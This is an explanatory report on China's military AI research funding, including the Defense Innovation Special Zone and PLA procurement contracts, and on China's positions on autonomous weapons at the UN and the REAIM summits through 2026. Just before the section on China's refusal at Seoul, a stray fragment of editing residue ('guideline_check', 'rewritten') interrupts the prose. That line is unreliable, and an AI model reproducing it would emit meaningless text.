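# China's Defense Innovation Special Zone and the international debate on military AI and autonomous weapons

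## The Special Zone and what military research funding shows

The National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone (国防科技创新特区) is a Chinese military research funding programme under the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. It reportedly supports artificial intelligence, among other fields. Over the same period, Chinese diplomats have argued at the United Nations for limits on autonomous weapons, and China has endorsed one of three summit declarations on military AI. China's leader has also agreed with the president of the United States that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Grants, purchase contracts and the writing of Chinese specialists can help show how the military's spending compares with these public positions, but each source has large gaps.

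China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Chinese Communist Party. The Central Military Commission, which Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics* describes as the country's top defence leadership and military command centre, oversees the PLA. Xi Jinping chairs the commission and also heads the party and the state. The commission appoints senior officers directly, and *Overtaking on the Curve?* (Lee, 2023) points out that this puts the PLA's use of AI at least nominally under the party's priorities and its leader's views. Xi therefore has authority over both the generals and the diplomats, but that alone does not show that either group's work guides the other's.

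An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition excludes a drone that a pilot steers by radio, and one that flies itself to an area but waits for an operator to approve each strike. States disagree on the exact definition, and China's is narrow. The disagreement matters for interpreting research budgets because most projects fund a component, such as a camera that recognises vehicles or software that keeps a group of drones in formation, that could be used in both autonomous and non-autonomous weapons.

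States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as blinding lasers. The treaty's member states have met on autonomous weapons since 2017 as a Group of Governmental Experts. They decide by consensus, so any member, including one that is developing autonomous weapons, can block a new protocol or demand weaker wording in return for its agreement. A state can also let a protocol pass and then decline to join it, since protocols bind only the states that accept them.

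### The Zone and the commission for military science

The Special Zone is a programme under the Central Military Commission, not a physical place. Chinese speakers use the same word, *tequ* (特区), for special economic zones such as Shenzhen, where the government relaxed its ordinary rules to try out market reforms. The programme's name probably alludes to those zones. The records described below do not show when the programme began, how it chooses projects, how much it spends or which AI topics it has paid for, but they do give a fair picture of the institutions and funding schemes around it.

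The general motive for such schemes is easier to document. NDU Press (2019) describes Xi's reforms of defence research and procurement as an attempt to move from absorbing existing technology to original innovation. That required a stronger research base, more tolerance of risk, more competition, and closer ties between civilian and military industry. A fund with "innovation" in its title fits this programme well, but this is circumstantial evidence and does not replace a founding document.

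The Central Military Commission has its own body for advanced research, the Science and Technology Commission, created in the military reorganisation of 2016. Kim (2026), in *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC*, describes its tasks as the strategic management of defence science and the military application of emerging technologies. Analysts often compare it to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. Kim warns against equating the two, and adds that there is still little primary-source information on the Commission's budget, staff and projects. The Science and Technology Commission is also easily confused with the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body created in 2023 that oversees national science policy.

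Some of the Commission's interests in AI are nonetheless publicly known. In The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, the analyst Elsa Kania describes a "rapid response small group" that the Commission set up in Shenzhen to help the PLA use commercial technology. Chinese reporting compared it to DIUx, the Pentagon's outreach office for technology companies. The group's early projects included human-machine cooperation and intelligent target recognition. The Commission also supported research at Tsinghua University in Beijing on operations in which people and machines work together.

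Target recognition is the closest of these topics to the subject of the UN talks. A recognition system labels objects in sensor data, such as tanks, ships and trucks. It is an intelligence tool if the label goes to an analyst's screen, and part of an autonomous weapon if the label goes straight to a weapon that then fires. The computer vision research behind the two may be nearly identical, and readers cannot tell from a two-word project description which use the funder had in mind.

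### From a grant to a weapon

Funding acknowledgements in Chinese research papers are one of the few public traces of military grants, but their value as evidence depends on what the grant funded. *Analysis of Layout of U.S. Defense Preresearch in Field of Data Intelligence* (Liu, Qin et al., 2020) credits a "strategic pilot programme" (战略先导计划) of the Science and Technology Commission, a different scheme from the Special Zone. Its authors worked at Tsinghua, the PLA's National Defence University, and a research academy of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defence conglomerate. The paper analyses US defence research, but a reader who saw only the funding line and the words "data intelligence" might suspect a weapons project.

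The paper surveys ten US defence projects, some on the foundations of machine intelligence and others on its use by people. Liu and colleagues identified trends in knowledge reasoning, adaptive algorithms and human-machine symbiosis. They advised China to remove bottlenecks in basic research, ensure that it fully controls the common technologies, and design uses that would create new defence capabilities. The acknowledgement proves that the Commission's money reached people who study military AI, but not that anyone acted on their advice.

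Some funding records omit even the research topic. A faculty page at China University of Mining and Technology lists an applied research project funded by the Science and Technology Commission, with asterisks in place of the title. The entry gives a project number, a start date of 1 December 2025 and a planned end date of 30 November 2026, and it classes the work as national-level defence science. The researcher belongs to a school of information and control engineering, so the project could involve AI, but it could also concern many other subjects. The entry does show that the Commission was still funding applied work at a civilian university at the end of 2025.

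Calls for proposals reveal more, because a funder has to tell applicants what it wants. The *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单* lists open calls for early-stage research on military information systems. It also belongs to a different programme from the Special Zone, but it illustrates how a Chinese military funder specifies a project. One call seeks an eye-tracking interface that would let soldiers in urban special operations select targets on a display and trigger commands by looking at them. The prototype must work with an augmented-reality helmet, calibrate itself in no more than 400 milliseconds, trigger correctly at least 90% of the time and trigger by mistake no more than 5% of the time. The call offers one institution up to 2 million yuan over 24 months.

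This project uses machine learning for combat, but the software serves a human who does the selecting, which is close to the opposite of an autonomous weapon. A count of military AI grants meant to measure China's interest in autonomous weapons would still include it. In the call, the funder asks for a prototype, research reports and patents, so such a project is also far from a fielded product. Before troops used the interface, some part of the PLA would have to test it with other equipment, order it in quantity, train people on it and decide when they may rely on it, and grant records don't cover those later steps.

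None of this means that the research lacks a military purpose. New regulations on prizes for military research, which Xi signed in 2025, make combat effectiveness "the sole benchmark", according to China's State Council. Although they cover prizes rather than the choice of grants, they leave little doubt that the leadership wants military science to improve combat effectiveness. They also tighten oversight of confidentiality, so outsiders will probably not see more public evidence of the research.

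### What the PLA buys

Purchase contracts are more directly tied to the armed forces than grants are, and researchers have studied them far more systematically. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the largest public study. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and with language models that sorted documents by content, and they checked a sample by hand. They counted a notice as AI-related if the contract supported the development or deployment of AI-enabled or autonomous technology. This broad definition includes translation software, virtual reality, logistics and factory robots as well as unmanned vehicles.

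Of the 3,789 organisations that appeared as bidders, 1,560 won at least one contract. The study focuses on the 338 that won two or more, with subsidiaries' contracts credited to their parent organisations. About 70% of these (243) were "nontraditional vendors", the study's term for companies that do not report state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions, but state-owned enterprises won the expensive contracts.

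| Supplier group (among the 338) | Total stated value | Average stated value | Contracts with no stated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

China Electronics Technology Group, whose research academy employed Liu and Qin, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned enterprise. Institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences together won 92, and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the PLA, won 114. Many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or concealed ties to the state, the authors write.

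The contract titles matter more than the suppliers for the comparison with China's diplomacy. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to model how a swarm of unmanned underwater vehicles that keeps its own formation could reorganise its mission. Northwestern Polytechnical University received almost $167,000 for an "intelligent decision control system" that combines human and machine. A drone maker within China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation won work on testing the sensors of its Rainbow-4 aircraft, and iFlytek Digital, a speech-technology company, won a contract for an auxiliary decision-support system. The underwater swarm is autonomous in the sense that the vehicles arrange themselves, but the contract title does not mention weapons, and keeping formation is a different function from choosing what to attack. The two decision systems seem, from their names, to keep a person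 involved, though a name is weak evidence about who makes the final choice.

The study also suggests that the PLA's AI procurement is growing. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. McFaul and colleagues put the increase at 16%, although their own counts imply about 20%. They compare only part of each year because a set of contracts from the first four months of 2023 is missing. The comparison also covers only two years, and the increase could reflect a change in what the PLA chooses to publish rather than in what it buys.

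The authors say that the notices exclude classified purchases, do not represent all PLA buying, and almost certainly understate the total. The 2,090 notices that state a value add up to $535.5 million over two years. Lee cites a 2021 estimate by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy that the PLA was spending between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI. If that range still held in 2023 and 2024, the priced contracts would account for between a tenth and a sixth of annual spending. This comparison is rough because the figures measure different things, and Lee stresses that Chinese defence spending is opaque. One estimate he cites puts military research and testing outside the official defence budget at about $25 billion in 2019. The comparison still suggests that the notices may miss most AI spending, and spending on the most sensitive weapons is the most likely to be missing.

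Lee reports that in an earlier sample of 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, more than a third were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. Other large groups were surveillance and reconnaissance, information and electronic warfare, and maintenance and logistics. Smaller numbers went to simulation, command and control, and automated target recognition. So the PLA was openly buying both autonomous vehicles and software that recognises targets. A system that combined the two and attacked without a human decision would meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but separate contracts do not show that anyone has combined them.

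After studying awards, CSET studied requests. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years, looking for AI in command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. The PLA was pursuing AI-enabled capabilities "across all domains", according to CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"*. The requests are good evidence that the PLA wants these capabilities but poor evidence that it has them. The recommendations in *China's Military AI Wish List* include continuing to monitor open sources for early signs of operational deployment, and paying attention to China's use of prototypes and short acquisition timelines, which could reduce the time between requesting a capability and fielding it.

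These records do not establish whether the Special Zone funds weapons that select their own targets, which is the question that matters most to the UN talks. The wider procurement evidence shows that the PLA wants AI in most of what it does, including functions that an autonomous weapon would need. But that evidence does not identify the Special Zone's projects, so it cannot show that the programme funds such weapons. Nor does the absence of visible projects mean that there are none, given how much the PLA classifies.

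### Doubts among Chinese specialists

Chinese experts write about military AI with more hesitation than the procurement record might suggest. Sam Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles about AI and warfare. It contrasts the leadership's belief that AI will be central to future wars with the obstacles and risks that Chinese defence experts see.

A director of the Science and Technology Commission had described AI as a chance of "overtaking on the curve", meaning passing stronger militaries. Most Chinese analysts whom Lee surveys thought the PLA was a long way from doing so. One assessment from 2018 found that it lacked AI tools to process the information its surveillance systems were already collecting. Others, including Xi, judged that it lacked the organisation and trained people for warfare that depends on linking many systems together. A 2021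 survey of Chinese state media found no official consensus in the PLA on the basic attributes of AI, and without one the military could not write doctrine for using it. Lee concluded in 2023 that the PLA was mostly improving how it handles information and getting more out of existing systems.

These judgments are less reliable now because they predate most of the contracts in the CSET studies, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Some of the pessimism should also be discounted, because officers and engineers who report that China lags behind the United States are often arguing for money to catch up. But the organisational complaints deserve more weight than the technical ones. Officers would still need to learn when to trust better models, and several of the problems Lee describes are likewise ones that better models alone would not solve.

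In June 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at the PLA's National Defence University had built an AI commander, a program that takes the role of the human commander in simulated war games, and had confined it to those simulations. Chinese military researchers were thus willing to see how a machine performs with full authority, at least where it commands no real forces. The restriction is consistent with a policy of keeping humans in charge of real operations. It is equally consistent with an early stage of development, since any army would test such a program in simulation before using it with troops. The article does not give enough information to distinguish between these explanations.

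## What China has told the United Nations about autonomous weapons

China's position at the United Nations is easier to trace than its military research because its diplomats put it in writing. In 2016 they supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Their April 2018 paper did not repeat that support. When they later returned to the idea in writing, they defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that hardly any weapon would qualify.

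### From a protocol to five characteristics

In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation*, which went to the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, China backed "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems). China doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, held that they could not weigh harm to civilians against military gain, and expected difficulty in deciding who would be responsible for an attack. Many states review the legality of new weapons themselves, but China considered this insufficient because the reviews differ from state to state and are not binding. It also warned that the weapons would make war cheaper and therefore more frequent.

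China modeled its proposal on the CCW's blinding laser protocol, which states adopted in 1995, before anyone had used such lasers in war. That protocol bans using or transferring the lasers but not developing them, and China's proposal likewise concerned use. China also wanted states to agree on a definition before discussing anything else. It rejected "meaningful human control", a phrase popular with supporters of a treaty, as too vague for the purpose.

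China submitted its next paper to the Group of Governmental Experts in April 2018. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, pointed out that the support for a protocol had disappeared. China now described a lethal autonomous weapon by five characteristics:

- Lethality, which China later explained as a sufficient lethal payload and the means to deliver it.
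- Autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- Impossibility of termination, so that "once started there is no way to terminate the device".
- Indiscriminate effect, meaning that the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- Evolution, meaning that the device learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

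A weapon must have all five characteristics to meet China's definition of an autonomous weapon. Kania read the 2018 list that way, and China confirmed it in 2022, when it repeated the list and proposed a ban on systems "with all of the five characteristics".

Three imaginary weapons show how much this leaves out. The first is a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. This one searches for tanks and attacks them by itself, but its operator can call it back. The second is a swarm of armed drones that divide targets among themselves and obey a stop command. The third keeps learning in the field, and nobody can switch it off.

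| Characteristic | Recallable loitering munition | Swarm with a stop command | Learning weapon that cannot be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention during the whole task | Doubtful, since the operator can step in | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes |
| Impossibility of termination | No | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No, if it attacks only tanks | Depends on its software | Only if it attacks regardless of target |
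| Evolution | No, if its software is fixed | Depends on its software | Yes, if its learning exceeds human expectations |
| Does it count? | No | No | Only if it also kills indiscriminately |

The recall function alone excludes the munition, no matter how freely it chooses which tanks to attack, and the stop command excludes the swarm. The learning weapon is also excluded if its makers have restricted it to attacking artillery, even though nobody could stop it or predict what it would learn next. A weapon that met all five conditions would be of little use to an army because it might attack the troops who launched it. The laws of war already forbid such a weapon because it could not distinguish soldiers from civilians, so a protocol with this scope would add very little to existing law.

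The definition is also unclear about a stop command that exists but does not get through. Enemies jam radio links, which is one of the main reasons armies want drones that can finish an attack alone. Operators might be able to stop a swarm on a test range but not over a battlefield.

In 2016 China described indiscriminate killing as a likely result of autonomous weapons and a reason to restrict them, but in 2018 it made indiscriminate killing part of the definition. A machine that learned to tell soldiers from civilians would therefore not count as an autonomous weapon under the 2018 definition, whereas in 2016 it would still have counted as one, with one fewer of China's objections applying to it.

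### The ban on use and the swarm contest

On 13 April 2018, a few days after the second paper came out, China's delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. China spoke twice that day in the debate on how states should respond to the weapons, according to a speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, reported that the delegation stressed that the ban was "limited to use only". A state could therefore have joined the protocol and still designed, tested and stockpiled the weapons.

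The same day, the Chinese air force released details of an upcoming contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The organisers wanted to evaluate technical progress and explore new ideas for combat with intelligent swarms.

The two announcements were formally compatible, though they look contradictory. A contest counts as development, which the proposed ban did not cover, and a swarm with a working stop command would fall outside China's definition anyway. This compatibility troubled Kania, who concluded that China's apparent commitment was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons. She described its position as "strategic ambiguity" that let China side with the states that wanted a ban while keeping its own options open.

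Kania supported this reading with evidence from outside the UN talks. The 2011 edition of the PLA's dictionary of military terms defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. This definition is far broader than the diplomats' five characteristics. PLA doctrine also includes "legal warfare", the use of law to restrict and discredit an adversary. Kania suggested that China might be trying to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue. She compared this with the UN talks on information security, where China condemned American "cyber hegemonism" while continuing to build its own offensive cyber forces.

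The strongest part of Kania's argument is the wording of the definition, which anyone can check. The coincidence of dates is weaker evidence, because nothing shows that the air force and the diplomats had coordinated, and a large government often makes two unrelated announcements on one day. The dictionary entry covers a broader category than lethal autonomous weapons, and Kania noted that military thinking had changed since 2011. Her suggestions about China's motives are informed guesses.

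She also gave reasons to think that the PLA would willingly accept some limits. She doubted that it would use fully autonomous weapons on a battlefield, partly because the technology of 2018 was too brittle. Her other reason, which has held up better, was that the PLA has a highly centralised command and hesitates to give its own officers much discretion, let alone machines. It seemed more comfortable with a person "on" the loop, who supervises a weapon and can step in, than many critics of these weapons are. A rule that humans must always be able to stop a weapon would therefore suit the PLA quite well.

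### China's case for defining the weapons first

In December 2021, China's arms control envoy, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI as a whole to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. As the *South China Morning Post* reported in *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, Li said China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" and to undermine other countries' sovereignty. China asked all states to follow humanitarian law and ethical norms when they develop AI weapons.

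China explained its reasoning most fully the next year, in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The technologies behind autonomous weapons are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military purposes. China argued that widening the discussion would raise more objections from states and make any result harder to reach. It therefore wanted the talks to focus on platforms that carry a lethal payload and can kill autonomously. A reconnaissance drone may fly and navigate largely on its own, but China saw no humanitarian problem if that autonomy plays no part in the "killing chain", the steps from observing a target to attacking it. China warned that a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence and even countries' right to use the technology peacefully.

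China then proposed sorting autonomous weapons into two groups. States would prohibit "unacceptable" systems, those with all five characteristics, through a legal instrument like the protocol on blinding lasers. "Acceptable" systems could have a high degree of autonomy as long as they remained under human control, complied with humanitarian law, and allowed people to suspend them at any time. Each country would decide how to regulate acceptable systems.

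The paper restored the support for a binding instrument that the 2018 paper had dropped. It also went beyond the ban on use by asking states for more "self-restraint" in research and development. But that restraint was voluntary, and the binding part applied only to the narrow group. The group could become even smaller, because China described the basic characteristics as "including but not limited to" the five it listed.

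Some weapons also fit neither group. A weapon that cannot be stopped but attacks only enemy radars falls outside the acceptable group because nobody can suspend it, and outside the unacceptable group because it does not kill indiscriminately. China proposed no rule for such a weapon, although it is much closer to what an army might want than a machine that kills everyone in its path.

China was not alone in wanting a definition early. The Group of Governmental Experts (2018) reported that some delegations thought a working definition essential, while others thought the lack of one should not hold up progress. The first group has a point, because a ban on "autonomy" alone might outlaw defensive guns that shoot down incoming missiles, or might be too vague for anyone to identify what it banned. States were able to ban blinding lasers partly because they agreed on a narrow description of them.

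The dual-use problem is a good reason to settle the definition early, but not to limit a treaty to weapons that are impossible to stop, because that condition has nothing to do with civilian technology. In a forum that works by consensus, any state that insists on agreeing the definition first can also delay the negotiations by refusing to agree.

### Waiting for "mature" conditions

By 2025 a sizeable group of states no longer wanted to wait for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes a joint statement, read out by Brazil that September, in which 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, known as the "rolling text". In November, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper on behalf of 44 named parties, which included France, Germany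 and Pakistan but not China.

In its October *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), China supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". The English version says states "should seek consensus" first on a working description of the weapons and on the scope of regulation. The Chinese original, *中国代表团在第80届联大一委关于常规武器的专题发言*, is firmer, saying that the parties should first reach agreement on these questions.

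A month later, China (2025) submitted a working paper to the CCW's annual meeting that included neither the condition nor the support. In it, China called the treaty "the most appropriate forum" for the subject, said it wanted the expert group to make substantive progress as soon as possible, and asked for a balance between military security and humanitarian concerns. It did not ask for a protocol or mention that it had ever proposed binding rules. These omissions may mean little, since the paper also dealt with landmines and the general work of the CCW.

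China has also not suggested that armies should avoid AI. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military use of AI had become "an irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

The expert group then supplied part of what China had said it was waiting for, a description of autonomous weapons. It appears in the group's report, which the chair told a UN preparatory meeting the group had adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the description covers a weapon that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention and can cause death. It excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides on the specific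 target and the timing.

This description is far broader than China's. The recallable munition would fit it because the software chooses the tank, and the swarm would fit it too. In the group's text, the ability to stop a weapon is a precaution that states should take where feasible, and a weapon that has it still fits the description. No member blocked the report, so China at least let this description pass. Doing so did not mean giving up its own definition, because states had agreed that the group's work would not prejudge the nature of any instrument.

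Eight weeks later the question came to a vote in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to adopt a draft resolution calling on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, 日本時事新聞 reported, and China abstained. It had also abstained in 2023, on the Assembly's first resolution about autonomous weapons.

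China's abstention is consistent with its position of October 2025, because the resolution called for negotiations now and China had asked for them later. China could fairly say that one of its conditions was still unmet. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, observed that the expert group had not agreed on what to prohibit or restrict. But now that there was a common description, "when the conditions are mature" had become a weaker reason to delay negotiations.

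### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with competing proposals for the expert group's next task. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. A more widely supported proposal set a deadline of 2028. The United States wanted a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

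*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. Russia had already blocked the agenda on the first day. By Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol", and supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions. At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three the text contained neither phrase, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

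Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold held both the United States and Russia responsible for weakening the text. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats who spoke to the *Guardian* accused Russia of deliberate filibustering but thought the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. The United States remained reluctant to accept binding rules, even though it said Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week.

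The result is a small advance on the previous mandate, under which the group only had to formulate "elements" of an instrument. It must now write the instrument, in ten days of meetings a year, and report in 2028. Its report must also recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol, though any member can still block that recommendation. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it a "watered-down mandate", as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

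China's role that week is hard to establish. Bot Mutiny, again summarising the *Guardian*, listed China and Iran with European and NATO states that "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol". This second-hand report does not quote the Chinese delegation, and no Chinese statement or conference record confirms it. The phrase is also vague, since the same summary names Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. "Willingness" may therefore mean anything from active support to a promise not to object.

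The report would fit China's earlier statements, since China had been willing in principle to negotiate a protocol in 2016, 2022 and October 2025. The report includes no definition that China attached to its support in Geneva. If China was still using the five characteristics as its definition, it could sign the resulting protocol and keep both the recallable munition and the swarm. If it accepted the expert group's description, the talks would cover both weapons, and China would have to negotiate over which of them to restrict.

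## China's choices at the summits on responsible military AI

China has also discussed military AI outside the UN, at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). They cover much more than autonomous weapons, including software that advises commanders, analyses intelligence or manages supplies. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Companies, researchers and campaigners attend alongside governments.

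Each summit has produced a text that states can endorse to show public support without taking on a legal duty. China has endorsed only the first. The commitment in that text is modest. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), the countries that endorsed it want the responsible use of AI "higher on the political agenda" and want to promote initiatives that contribute to it.

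| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsing states | About 60 | 61 | 35 at the summit, 45 later |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Human role | Responsibility and oversight | Also judgement and control over the use of force | Judgement, which AI advice should not replace |
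| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control and involvement | No mention |

### The Hague and the American declaration

The Call to Action from REAIM (2023) bans no weapons, and most of its 25 points are about studying military AI and exchanging experience. The endorsing states recognised that a military may fall behind if it adopts AI late and may cause accidental harm if it adopts it too early. They promised to work to ensure that "humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" and stressed human oversight. They also invited governments to write national strategies.

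Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control. A commander who launches a drone that selects its own target can be held responsible for the result without having controlled that selection. A state could therefore endorse the Call to Action and still build a weapon that attacks without human approval.

Counts of the endorsements vary slightly. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57 states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Dutch foreign minister Hoekstra (2023) spoke of more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. Courthouse News reported that China and the United States had both signed, and that twenty other countries at the summit had not, for unclear reasons.

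Hoekstra also thanked the United States for starting its own work on norms. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which other states can join. The declaration is separate from the summit texts, although Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* reports that South Korean officials later said the Blueprint covered many of the same points. There is no sign that China has joined the declaration.

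### What changed in Seoul

More than 90 states attended the Seoul summit and 61 supported the Blueprint for Action, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China attended but chose not to endorse the blueprint. CISS (2024) reported that China sent an official delegation and that a centre at Tsinghua University brought Chinese experts at South Korea's invitation. Russia, by contrast, was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine, as DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* explains.

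Much of the Blueprint from REAIM (2024) should have been easy for China to accept. The endorsing states agreed that international law applies to military AI, that machines can never take over human responsibility, and that work on responsible use should not hamper research. They also called for an open discussion that considers countries' different security concerns and levels of development, which is close to what Chinese diplomats often ask for.

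The most conspicuous addition concerned nuclear weapons. The Blueprint's supporters called it especially crucial to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. This covers much more than the order to launch, because software that analyses satellite images for signs of an incoming attack helps to inform the decision, and software that passes on the order helps to execute it. A government could insist that only its leader may order a launch and still not want to commit publicly to human control over its warning systems.

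The Blueprint was also more demanding about conventional force. Its supporters wanted "appropriate human involvement" in developing and using military AI, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. This clause alone seems unlikely to have deterred China, because "appropriate" leaves each state a lot of room and China had itself proposed in 2022 that acceptable autonomous weapons should remain under human control. China might still have found the wording vague, since it had rejected "meaningful human control" as vague in 2016.

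Two smaller additions in the Blueprint could have troubled China. One was a call for strong measures to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI. China worries about restrictions on its access to technology, so it might have seen this as support for export controls. In a UN statement in October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs insisted that non-proliferation should not undermine countries' right to peaceful uses of science and technology. The Blueprint partly addresses this concern by adding that such measures should not undermine fair access to AI outside the military. The other addition was a mention of the American Political Declaration in a list of relevant initiatives. This seems a weak reason for refusing the whole text, because the states only "acknowledged" these initiatives and the same list includes the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

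### Explanations of the refusal

text's citation if needed, and I avoided it by using commas.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
China's government did not say why it had declined. The day after the summit, a Chinese television reporter asked the foreign ministry about China's participation. Spokesperson Mao Ning answered that the delegation had explained China's principles, which were well recognised by other parties (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). The principles were prudence and responsibility, AI for good, a people-centred approach, "agile governance" and multilateralism. Mao did not mention the Blueprint, and Fox News (2024) noted that she gave no reason for the refusal.

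In *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), the state-run Global Times complained that foreign outlets had "hyped" the fact that China was among roughly 30 countries that attended but did not back the Blueprint. It did not explain why China had withheld its support. It reported that the head of the delegation, Ma Shengkun of the foreign ministry's arms control department, asked major powers to respect other countries' security concerns and to prevent an arms race. Ma also recommended risk assessment and staff training. The Blueprint's supporters had raised most of the same points.

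Outside commentators have focused on the nuclear clause. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) presented the Blueprint as a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which China declined to make. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, listed the clause among the Blueprint's three most important points. The clause could explain China's refusal, since it was new and China had endorsed an earlier text without it. But many other parts of the Blueprint were also new, and nobody has produced an account from the Chinese side that singles out the nuclear clause.

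Two months after Seoul, Xi agreed with President Biden in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China therefore probably did not object to the principle itself. It could still have objected to how broad the Seoul wording was, or to accepting a nuclear commitment at a summit of some 90 states, most of which have no nuclear weapons.

A more general explanation may be that China was happier to support a discussion than its results. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters in Seoul that the Hague summit was an effort to create "shared understanding" and that states were now "getting more towards action". He was describing the progress of the summits, however, and did not claim to know China's reasons.

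### A Coruña without either power

The third summit offers a rough test of these explanations, because China still did not endorse the text even though several passages it might have disliked were gone. The Pathways to Action from REAIM (2026) contains no nuclear clause, does not mention the American declaration, and does not repeat the Blueprint's phrase about control over the use of force. The endorsing states agreed that AI systems that support decisions should "support, not replace" human judgement, and that the right degree of human involvement depends on circumstances such as the task and the operators' training and fatigue.

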